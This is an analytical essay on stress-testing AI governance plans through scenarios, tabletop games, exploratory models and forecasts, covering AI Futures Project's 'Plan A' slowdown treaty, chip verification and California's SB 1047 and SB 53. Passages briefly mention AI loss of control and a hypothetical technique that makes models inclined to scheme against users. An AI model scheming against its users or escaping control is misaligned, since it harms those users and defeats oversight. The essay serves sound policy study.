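In a scenario set in March 2028, a developer discovers that a model it uses internally has crossed a danger threshold in the developer's safety framework. The framework requires security improvements that will take six months, and a rival is two months behind, so the developer will lose its lead if it waits. If it carries on without the improvements, an auditor may report the violation later in the year, and the company risks a fine of up to $1 million. The developer avoids both the delay and the fine by rewriting its framework with a higher threshold,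 so it is in compliance when the auditor arrives in the autumn.

Publicity may not be enough to stop this. Customers and journalists could read the new framework and object, but Anthropic publicly dropped its pledge to pause.

The story suggests amending the law to make the auditor report every weakening of the framework since the last audit and judge the reason for each. It also raises a question about timing, because an annual audit can come many months after the decision that mattered. A reader could find both problems by studying the text of the law, but they are easier to see in a story where the company has a rival and a deadline.

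### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a far longer example. It tells the story of a verified slowdown by the United States and China, and was published in July 2026 after about a year of work. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Greenblatt, who is confident that a partial version of the plan would still help, therefore helped write it.

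The story follows the rule that the American government makes only good decisions, but everyone else behaves naturally and will obstruct the United States when it benefits them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new president proposes joint regulation to China. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if each expects the other to cheat. The two governments begin with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.

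Then they look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The paper estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of all AI chips. The chips go into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can see how the chips are used.

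From the early 2030s, existing companies train better models in these centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. Other countries get access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

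The missing 1.5 per cent of chips largely determines how long the slowdown can safely last. A government could hide them and secretly train a military AI, but AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. In the comments on the group's announcement, a reader asked why it would take so long when an open race would have taken about a year. A member of the team answered that the secret project in the story has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world would have the equivalent of about 200 million by the start of 2029, with roughly half of them doing AI research. The secret project would therefore have about a two-hundredth of the computing power previously used for AI research.

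That answer depends on how many chips the inspectors find. If they found only 95 per cent, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large, and the ten-year margin would shrink. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually need no more equipment than a university owns. No inspection could then find every project. For these reasons, and because treaties tend to break down, the authors want to finish within a decade or two.

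### What the writing changed

While drafting the story, the team wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. They noticed that a reliable agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. AI Futures Project reports that this also changed what it wants governments to do now.

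Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. If it takes two and the agreement begins in early 2030, the work has to start by early 2028, before the election that brings the story's wise president to power. A less wise predecessor or a charitable foundation would therefore have to pay for it.

This is probably the exercise's most useful result, because the technology would be useful even if nobody adopted Plan A. For example, MIRI's draft treaty would also need it.

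The authors also sketched four alternatives, which TheZvi summarises. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses up its lead on safety work before going ahead. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is a shutdown of AI development. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but think it would be hard to win support for and would eventually break down.

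The comparison is uneven, however, because Plan A got a year of work and more than a dozen supplements. A member of the team said in the comments that he had gone into less detail on the alternatives and let their endings trail off. Plan S may look worse partly because nobody has spent a year fixing its flaws.

One reader tried to repair it by suggesting that the two countries destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines inside the factories. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new one. A member of the team replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a bigger advantage if nobody else had powerful AI. The reader answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably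 not start such a project, and that spies would probably find it if they did.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo cites about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures put the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe at about 4 to 17 per cent (0.05 × 0.85 and 0.2 × 0.85). The authors still recommend the plan because they consider every alternative worse, which is a judgement about its merit rather than its feasibility.

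Many readers doubted that either government would sign. TheZvi reports the view of a commentator called Yishan, who thinks that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. If the United States insists on staying ahead, the two countries have no terms they could both accept. TheZvi agrees that finding such terms would be difficult at best, but points out that other agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them attractive. Few people in January 2020 would have predicted lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments.

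A reader of the announcement pointed out that the story distinguishes between the interests of the American president, Congress and the heads of AI companies, but mostly treats China as a single actor. Plan A might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would have to sign it. The reader was in effect applying the equilibrium test to the people who make the decision instead of the country they represent.

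Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, asked whether Plan A's authors knew how the Chinese state works. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China is in a terrible position because it is behind, and its authors expect China's leaders to realise how much that matters as AI improves. This is a good reason for China to want some agreement, but it does less to explain why its leaders would accept the parts of this one that threaten their own position, such as letting the public see what regulators are doing and why.

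Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, asks what the two governments would do if they disagreed about whether a project was safe. Each could destroy the other's data centres, but the plan gives them no procedure for settling the dispute before that. The critic asks whether the world is supposed to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the discussion of the critique, a member of the team behind the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one. He thinks even the loose version is a significant improvement. He may be right, but the gap is real, and fairly dangerous if governments have only days to react.

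### Which parts are recommendations?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped criticise drafts of the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell its aims from its forecasts. The authors may have included an event because they want it, or because they think it would happen anyway. For example, the plan has a handover of power in 2040, but Ngo would prefer a slower one, and according to TheZvi, so would the authors. A reader who took the date as advice would therefore be mistaken.

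Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopes from the realistic parts. In the response to Krier, the authors say they wish they had done better, but that the format makes some confusion unavoidable. They still prefer this format to ordinary policy papers, whose writers can avoid making any real claims about the future.

Readers also had trouble telling which details the plan depended on. Many argued about "total research transparency", the rule that companies must publish their training code and algorithms. Some thought companies would never accept it, and others thought it would help secret projects. A member of the team then said, in the discussion below the response to Krier, that this rule was not a load-bearing part of Plan A and that a looser one would do. But Greenblatt counts very strong transparency as part of the plan's core. The two statements may be compatible,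 but a list of load-bearing assumptions, like the one Dewar recommends, would have saved time.

Economic growth, by contrast, may be a detail that matters more than it seems to. In the story, the American economy grows by more than 80 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and a yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. TheZvi thinks that these forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. But the authors also expect such payments to help keep the agreement popular, and they think Plan S would collapse partly because it lacks them. If growth were ordinary, Plan A would lose some of that advantage.

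### Too weak, or unnecessary

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people who use AI systems to solve alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept it. He sees some hope that the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S, a full halt. Plan A describes Plan S as a serious proposal that might even be better, so the disagreement is mainly over how long a halt could last and whether AI systems can be trusted to help with alignment.

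The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejected the premise, finding the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those, like him, who don't. More detail about chip inspections would not answer that objection. In the discussion of the response to Krier, a member of the team accepted that the plan makes sense only if AI can become much smarter than humans.

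So the story tests the plan but not its premise. Andy Masley, who reviewed an early version, has no firm opinion on how hard alignment is or how quickly AI could transform the economy. He was surprised by how difficult it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he had accepted the assumptions. This is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the plan is robust.

### Answering a story with a story

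Krier also objected to the format, arguing that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that the level of detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. The authors replied that coherence is hard to achieve. They often wrote up an idea they liked, found that it conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two. Both points can be true, because writing can remove the contradictions in a story and still leave it dependent on a false assumption about politics.

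Writing a rival story with the same plan in it is a good way to expose such an assumption. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement did this for Plan A's limits on new algorithms. In the reader's story, an Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, though the usual benchmarks don't show it, and they write to the American AI safety institute. The institute has 200 employees and is also receiving complaints about bias in a European model, persuasion by a Brazilian one, and an ocean data centre that is harming fish.

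By the time the Americans make progress with the Indian regulator, several other companies have probably copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. A month later, researchers find signs that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme against their users. The institute needs another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and a conference.

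The reader concludes that regulators could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, and would do better to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. The factor of two is a guess. But the story contains a specific claim about how regulators behave when the evidence is ambiguous and they have other work. A revised plan could address it by giving the institute more staff, a deadline, or the power to suspend a technique while it investigates.

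### Giving each part to a different person

In a written scenario, one team decides what everybody does and may make the plan's opponents too cooperative without noticing. A tabletop exercise reduces this problem by giving each role to a different player. The organiser describes a situation, the players decide what their governments or companies do, and the organiser works out the results and moves the scenario forward in time. RAND runs a series of these exercises on advanced AI, called Infinite Potential. AI Futures Project finds its own game useful because each player follows the goals and incentives of a role, so the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium.

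A game could test the gap in Plan A's procedure for disputes. Suppose it is 2032, and American inspectors find 20,000 undeclared chips in China. One player is the American president, another is Xi Jinping, and others run each country's leading companies. Xi knows whether the chips belong to a secret project or went undeclared because of a clerical error, but the president doesn't. The president can publicly accuse China, ask for an explanation, destroy data centres or say nothing. The company heads can lobby for their own interests. The organiser can then run the same scenario again with a joint commission that has two weeks to investigate, to see whether the commission changes the players' choices.

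A few sessions of a game are weak evidence of how often a plan would fail. An agreement with a 45 per cent chance of collapsing in each session would still survive five in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵), so five survivals hardly rule out a failure rate that high. After 20 survivals, the same reasoning would lower the figure to about 14 per cent. This reasoning also assumes that the sessions are independent, which they won't be if the same people keep coming back. Games are better used to discover how a plan could fail than to estimate how likely those failures are.

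Players also differ from the people they represent. Someone who volunteers to play out an AI crisis probably knows more about AI than most presidents, and risks nothing by making a brave decision. A commenter on the scenario scrutiny essay thinks the equilibrium test fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, who in the commenter's view often acts from ego or on a whim. The essay already partly covers this, since it allows actors to behave irrationally as long as the writer gives the reason. An organiser can do something similar by secretly telling one player to take offence easily, or to care only about the next election.

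### How far to trust a vivid story

People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. "China signs an agreement in 2030 after a cyberattack shuts down its banks" is easier to picture than "China signs an agreement in 2030", but it can't be more likely, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. A writer who has spent a year adding such details is especially prone to this mistake. AI Futures Project suggests that attachment to one scenario may be the biggest risk of scenario writing. It also warns that writers can become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, and says outside reviewers can help find those parts.

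It is easier to show that writing or acting out a plan changes it than that doing so leads to better decisions. For Plan A, the main evidence is the authors' own account of the verification programme and the ideas they discarded, which shows that writing changed their minds but not that their decisions improved. They have also had some success as forecasters, and Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI. But predicting what AI will be able to do is a different skill from designing a treaty, and Krier says that *AI 2027* got a lot wrong about government. In a fairer test, two teams would start with the same draft plan, only one would write a scenario, and outsiders who didn't know which team had done so would count the faults that remained in each plan.

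Even a team that writes scenarios well can cover only a few possible futures. AI Futures Project tries to write many scenarios, with different starting conditions and turning points, because its best guess about the future may still be unlikely. But CFG's questions alone allow 512 combinations of answers, too many to write a scenario for each.

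## How can a plan be tested against many futures at once?

Exploratory modelling means running a simple model many times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which a plan fails. A team can write perhaps a dozen careful scenarios in a year, but a computer can test a plan in thousands of simpler ones. The simpler scenarios leave out details that a written one could include, such as which minister objects to inspections.

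The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just occupied. The voyage would take two months, and everyone knew which forces would meet, so RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked how a model could give insight if they couldn't trust its predictions. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, thinks this was the wrong question, because a simulation too crude to predict the war might still have helped the British decide which forces to bring.

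### Robust Decision Making, step by step

In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) illustrates his method, Robust Decision Making, with a choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. He and a colleague first analysed this choice in 2000.

The analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that links them. In the climate study, the goals were high economic output and low greenhouse gas emissions. The options were a carbon tax, a subsidy, both, or neither. The model simulated producers that chose between high-, medium- and low-emission energy sources and learned from one another how well the new sources worked. It had 30 uncertain inputs, including how fast clean energy would get cheaper, how cautious buyers were, and how much damage a warmer climate would do.

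Next, the analysts run each option under many combinations of inputs. Lempert and his colleague kept only combinations that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. From these they selected 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. Although all matched the past, their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Testing four options in each future took 6,444 runs.

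The analysts then search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. They usually use an algorithm that looks for a short description, such as "demand grows quickly and rainfall drops", that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. No such algorithm was available for the climate study, so the researchers picked out the five inputs that mattered most for emissions and compared the options' regret. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone were consistently worse than a tax alone or a tax combined with a subsidy. The tax alone did best if clean technology spread easily and warming did little damage, but the combination was only slightly worse in those futures and much better in the rest.

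Finally, the analysts revise the plan and run it again. They often make it adaptive by adding signposts and deciding in advance how to respond to them. In the climate study, the tax would fall back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy would end once the technology had won a large enough share of the market or clearly failed to. The researchers also had a computer search for a future that contradicted their conclusion by varying the 24 inputs they had mostly ignored. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

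Lempert prefers to show decision-makers the conditions under which one option becomes better than another, rather than name a single best plan. People with different expectations can then see what they would have to believe to prefer each option.

### What it changed in Lima

The method has influenced real spending. SEDAPAL, the water utility of Lima, Peru, had a master plan with a long list of projects but did not know how the climate or the economy would change. Kalra, Groves and colleagues helped the utility look for an investment strategy that would keep the water supply reliable in as many futures as possible without wasting money (*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, 2015).

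The utility learned that it could have a reliable supply without building everything in the plan. According to the World Bank, it could save 25 per cent of the investment cost, or more than $600 million. The analysis also shifted the utility's attention towards pricing and reducing demand. Kalra and colleagues add that the analysis helped win over the agencies that regulate the utility and approve its budget, and let the utility postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more about climate and demand.

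This account comes from Kalra and colleagues, who did the work and include an employee of SEDAPAL. The saving is an estimate of what the utility did not need to spend. It does not show whether the cheaper plan will keep Lima supplied in a severe drought, which may take decades to find out.

Southern California's main water supplier has used the method to choose signposts. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how analysts ran the supplier's planning model over many thousands of cases, varying future demand, the climate, the yield of local sources and problems carrying out the plan. They then used statistics to group the results and identify which developments the supplier should monitor. The supplier had the next version of its plan tested in the same way in a study that RAND completed in early 2020, according to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern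 California Case Study*.

### A ten-year slowdown in nine cases

A very small model is enough to show how this could work for an AI treaty. Suppose the United States and China agree to a ten-year slowdown, and one of them secretly keeps a share *s* of the computing power that frontier AI uses on the day they sign. The secret project never gets more chips, but better algorithms let the same chips do *g* times as much every year. After *t* years, the project is equivalent to *s* × *g*ᵗ of the frontier as it stood at signing. It catches up with that frontier when the product reaches 1, which takes

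years = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*).

The plan fails if this happens in less than ten years. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of chips, which would leave a hidden share of 1.5 per cent. We also test 0.5 per cent for a better search and 5 per cent for a worse one. For the yearly gain, we use 3, the estimate MIRI used for its draft treaty, along with a slower alternative of 1.5 and a faster one of 6.

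*The author's own calculation, much simplified: years until the hidden project catches up*

| Hidden share | Gain of 1.5 a year | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The slowdown lasts more than ten years in only two of the nine cases (13.1 and 10.4 years), both with the slowest gain. With 1.5 per cent hidden and a gain of 3, the secret project catches up in 3.8 years.

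The next step is to find what the failures have in common. Six of the seven failures and none of the successes have a gain of 3 or more, whereas only three of the failures have a hidden share of 5 per cent. With a gain of 3, cutting the hidden share from 5 to 0.5 per cent delays the secret project by only 2.1 years. With 1.5 per cent hidden, cutting the gain from 3 to 1.5 delays it by 6.5 years. If the gain stays at 3, a ten-year slowdown would require inspectors to miss no more than about one chip in 59,000 (3¹⁰). In this model, the plan therefore depends more on slowing algorithmic progress than on finding every chip.

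Slowing algorithmic progress may be very hard. The critic of Plan A who wrote the story about an Indian company's dataset guessed that regulators could at best halve its speed. That would double every figure in the table, but the middle case would still be only 7.6 years.

A planner could respond by having the agreement run for three years at a time. It would then last its first term in five of the nine cases, and in a sixth it would fall short by about two weeks. The yearly gain could serve as a signpost, and a sudden rise could prompt the governments to renegotiate early. With 1.5 per cent hidden, a ten-year term is safe only if the yearly gain stays below about 1.52.

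The model leaves out a great deal. The cheating government might buy or build more chips, which would shorten the times. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a small secret project might improve more slowly than assumed in the table. A spy or a defector might expose the project. The gain will also vary from year to year.

The model also assumes that a secret project becomes dangerous once it reaches the frontier as it stood at signing. AI Futures Project's estimate of more than ten years is for an intelligence explosion, which may require much more than reaching that frontier. If legal projects keep improving under the agreement, as they do in Plan A, a secret project that has only reached the old frontier may not threaten anyone.

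### How far these methods have reached AI governance

So far, people have mostly proposed such tests for AI policy rather than run them. Under one 2026 proposal for exploratory modelling, a small team would build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, and think tanks would adapt it to test their own plans. The proposal uses a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to show why written scenarios are not enough. China might blockade exports, blockade supplies or invade. The chip factories might be destroyed by their owner, defended, captured intact or left idle because staff stay home. That makes 12 combinations, without counting differences in how the American or Dutch governments have prepared.

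Nobody had built the model when the proposal appeared. According to the proposal, think tanks now make different mistakes because they work separately, but they might all overlook the same thing if they used versions of the same model.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) also recommends Robust Decision Making but does not carry it out. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and rarely cover how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. For each scenario, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps between the plans. For example, a developer's plan might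 depend on a cloud provider cutting off a customer within an hour, while the provider's own plan allows two days.

The registry could reward better plans with, for example, access to public computing power, and companies could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might still file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out.

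A later paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), goes further and includes a small trial. It examines what a government must be able to do whichever crisis occurs, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model. Its example is the United Kingdom, where pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for influenza and was then unready for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

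The team collected 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied three features within each kind, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid choosing only familiar scenarios. They had seen a careless selection distort an American list of emergency capabilities, which focused heavily on terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it were about terrorism.

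For each pairing, the raters judged whether the capability would be relevant, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and what harm it might do. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

In this trial, a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in most of the scenarios that called for it. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, 12 capabilities were useful and had no substitute. Even if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready, a government would have all 12 ready only 54 per cent of the time (0.95¹²).

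Mengesha and colleagues also ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly all of them. If this held up in a larger study, a government could start on these two before deciding how much risk to accept. But the rankings agree partly because four of the five rules count any capability that helps somewhat. Under the fifth, which counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing models already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the most of any capability.

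The team presents these results as illustrations and does not stand by the particular ranking. The trial also assessed only what a generic, competent government would need. It did not check what any real government has, and it tested no policy, so it does not show whether a particular law would meet those needs.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026), the fourth of these 2026 works, did test existing rules. It checked 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, making 75 cases. The scenarios covered five areas of university life, with three levels of AI independence in each. In one area, a student uses AI to help follow a lecture, then sends an AI system to attend class, and finally has one represent the student in an appeal.

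For each case, Poudyal asked whether the documents recognised the situation, gave someone the authority to decide, were consistent with one another, set out a procedure, protected the people affected and provided for change. A strong answer to one question could not make up for a missing answer to another, since a good statement of principle doesn't help a student who cannot find out who decides. He fixed the scenarios, documents and scoring rules before he began.

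| Role of the AI | Cases with a usable answer | Cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a person | 16 | 9 |
| Does a task that a person delegates | 4 | 21 |
| Acts largely on its own | 0 | 25 |

The documents never directly contradicted each other. The most common fault, found in 50 cases, was that they named a responsible person or office without giving adequate criteria or a procedure for making decisions. A university could therefore add another statement of principles and still have nearly all the same gaps.

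Poudyal did all the coding himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have scored the cases the same way. The rules were also strict, and a more lenient reader might have passed some of the 30 cases in which vague authority was the only outright failure. Staff may also handle a strange case sensibly without written instructions. The test shows whether the documents lead to a decision, but not whether the decision would be a good one. Poudyal's work is still the only one of the four to test a policy that anyone had adopted, and a legislature could use the same procedure on a draft bill without a computer model.

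### Conditional forecasts

A planner can also ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if governments adopt the plan, and how likely it is if they don't. These conditional forecasts take little effort to collect, and forecasters can use knowledge that is hard to put into an equation. But the difference between the two answers may not be the effect of the plan, because governments do not adopt plans at random, and their reasons for adopting one may also affect the outcome.

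Suppose half of all plausible futures are dangerous and half are calm, and a treaty lowers the risk in both. But governments usually sign it only when they are frightened.

*Invented numbers, for illustration only*

| | Dangerous futures | Calm futures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 30% | 4% |

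If governments signed the treaty in every future, the overall risk of catastrophe would be 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if they never signed it. But most of the futures with a treaty are dangerous, so a perfectly accurate forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent if governments sign and about 9 per cent if they don't. A careless reader would wrongly conclude from these forecasts that the treaty doubles the risk.

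The error can also make a plan look better than it is. Leaders who trust each other are more likely to sign a treaty, and they might have avoided a dangerous race even without one.

The planner can reduce the problem by asking for separate forecasts for dangerous and calm futures, as in the table, though forecasters may not think of every difference that matters. She can also ask them to imagine that the treaty passes or fails by a single vote, because the two worlds should otherwise be much alike. This only works if forecasters take the instruction seriously, which is hard to check.

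Scoring the forecasts is also difficult. If governments sign the treaty, nobody will learn what would have happened without it, so the half of the forecasts that assume no treaty can't be checked. A forecast about catastrophe by 2040 also can't be scored in time to inform a decision in 2027. Planners can ask about earlier events, such as whether a company will report a stolen model within a year of a new security law, but then they have to assume that those events are a good guide to the later danger.

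Forecasts and exploratory models can support each other. In the nine-case model, the ten-year slowdown holds with 1.5 per cent of computing power hidden if algorithms improve by a factor of less than about 1.52 a year. A planner can ask forecasters how likely algorithms are to stay below that rate, given specific limits on research. This question is narrower than whether the treaty prevents a catastrophe, and researchers can measure the actual rate each year.

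### Does a model only return its makers' assumptions?

A model can show people implications of their assumptions that they hadn't seen. Critics often object that a model can only give back what its makers put in, which in a sense is true of all deduction. The nine-case model contains no information about chips or treaties beyond two ranges of numbers and a formula. But someone might accept every input and still be surprised that reducing the hidden chips by nine-tenths gains only about two years.

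The objection is much stronger against counting successes. The count of two in nine depends on which values the author chose, so it isn't a 22 per cent chance of success. With gains of 1.2, 1.5 and 3 instead of 1.5, 3 and 6, the slowdown would last ten years in five of the nine cases. A count from thousands of runs can have the same fault if the analyst chose the ranges badly. It is safer to report the conditions under which the plan fails than the count, because those conditions don't change when someone adds easy cases to the table.

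Changing the inputs also does not test the formula itself. The nine cases assume that a secret project benefits from every improvement in algorithms, whereas the Plan A team puts the usable share at about 38 per cent with open research and 7 per cent under strict secrecy. If we apply the 38 per cent figure to the yearly gain, so that the chips improve by *g*⁰·³⁸ instead of *g*, every time in the table becomes about 2.6 times as long. The middle case rises from 3.8 years to about 10.1. Five of the nine cases then last at least ten years, and all nine do if the share is 7 per cent.

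So one change to the formula can rescue the plan. Algorithms would still matter more than hidden chips, but governments might gain more by keeping research secret than by slowing it down. That secrecy would conflict with Plan A's preference for openness. A critic who works through the model can find this disagreement and argue about it, which would be harder if the planner had only announced that a slowdown would last ten years.

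Expert ratings have the same weakness as equations. When Mengesha and colleagues judged whether a government could contain a runaway AI system, they had no past case to consult, and they concede that such ratings reflect what the raters already believed. They suggest asking many experts and requiring them to give their reasons before their scores. That would reveal disagreements, but the experts could still share a mistaken belief.

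Analysts can rely less on assumptions if they can check their model against historical data. Lempert and his colleague could discard any climate future that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic data. A model of AI futures could be checked against the growth in computing power and in METR's time horizon, but not against the success or collapse of an AI treaty, because there has never been one. Its makers would have to borrow their assumptions about treaties from arms control or guess, and running the model more times would not improve those guesses.

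## When is a plan good enough to back in public?

No test can remove every doubt about a plan, so an advocate eventually has to decide whether to argue for it anyway. Arguing for a plan has effects even if it never becomes law. A campaign takes up time that legislators could have given to another bill, and it can prompt opponents to organise. If the plan later goes badly, people will be slower to trust its supporters.

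Suppose a strong bill would be worth 8 points more than having no law, and a modest rival bill 5 points more. A campaign for the strong bill raises its chance of passing from 10 to 15 per cent, an average gain of 0.4 points (0.05 × 8). But the campaign also draws supporters away from the rival bill, whose chance falls from 50 to 40 per cent, an average loss of 0.5 points (0.1 × 5). The campaign does slightly more harm than good, even though the strong bill is a good one.

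The example compares the bill with no law and with the rival bill, both of which could happen. People arguing about AI policy often compare a plan with an ideal instead. A critic of a treaty may compare it with rapid progress in which nothing goes wrong, and a critic of a modest law may compare it with a treaty that every country obeys. These comparisons don't help an advocate decide what to back this year.

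### California's two bills

California legislators passed two bills on frontier AI developers, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, and only the second became law. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before training them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would also have let the state attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

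Supporters wanted rules in place before a catastrophe. Critics thought the required "kill switch" was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source development. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view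 that there was no problem to solve.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the group still recommended mostly the same policies Newsom had vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed the group's report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

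| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocols and a way to shut the model down fully | No duties |
| Before release | Risk assessment and reasonable safeguards | A public report on the model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
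| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $500 million in computing, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. This comparison comes mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Much of the narrowing happened while SB 53 was going through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. By then Anthropic supported the bill.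 The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended further, and two other business groups opposed it outright.

These changes do not address Newsom's objection about large models. SB 53 still selects developers by the computation they use in training, and its revenue threshold limits the main duties to even fewer companies. The changes mainly reduced the burden on developers, which had also worried him (Michigan Public, 2024). This suggests that the burden mattered more to him than the choice of threshold, though he may have had reasons he did not put in writing.

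The same author, with two of the same three sponsoring groups, passed SB 53, a much narrower bill, one year later. It isn't clear that SB 53 passed because it was narrower, since other things had also changed. By then Newsom had received a report from experts he had appointed, a leading developer had come out in support, and AI had advanced. Nor can anyone tell whether SB 53 would have passed without SB 1047. The earlier fight may have made the later bill look moderate, or it may have delayed supporters by a year.

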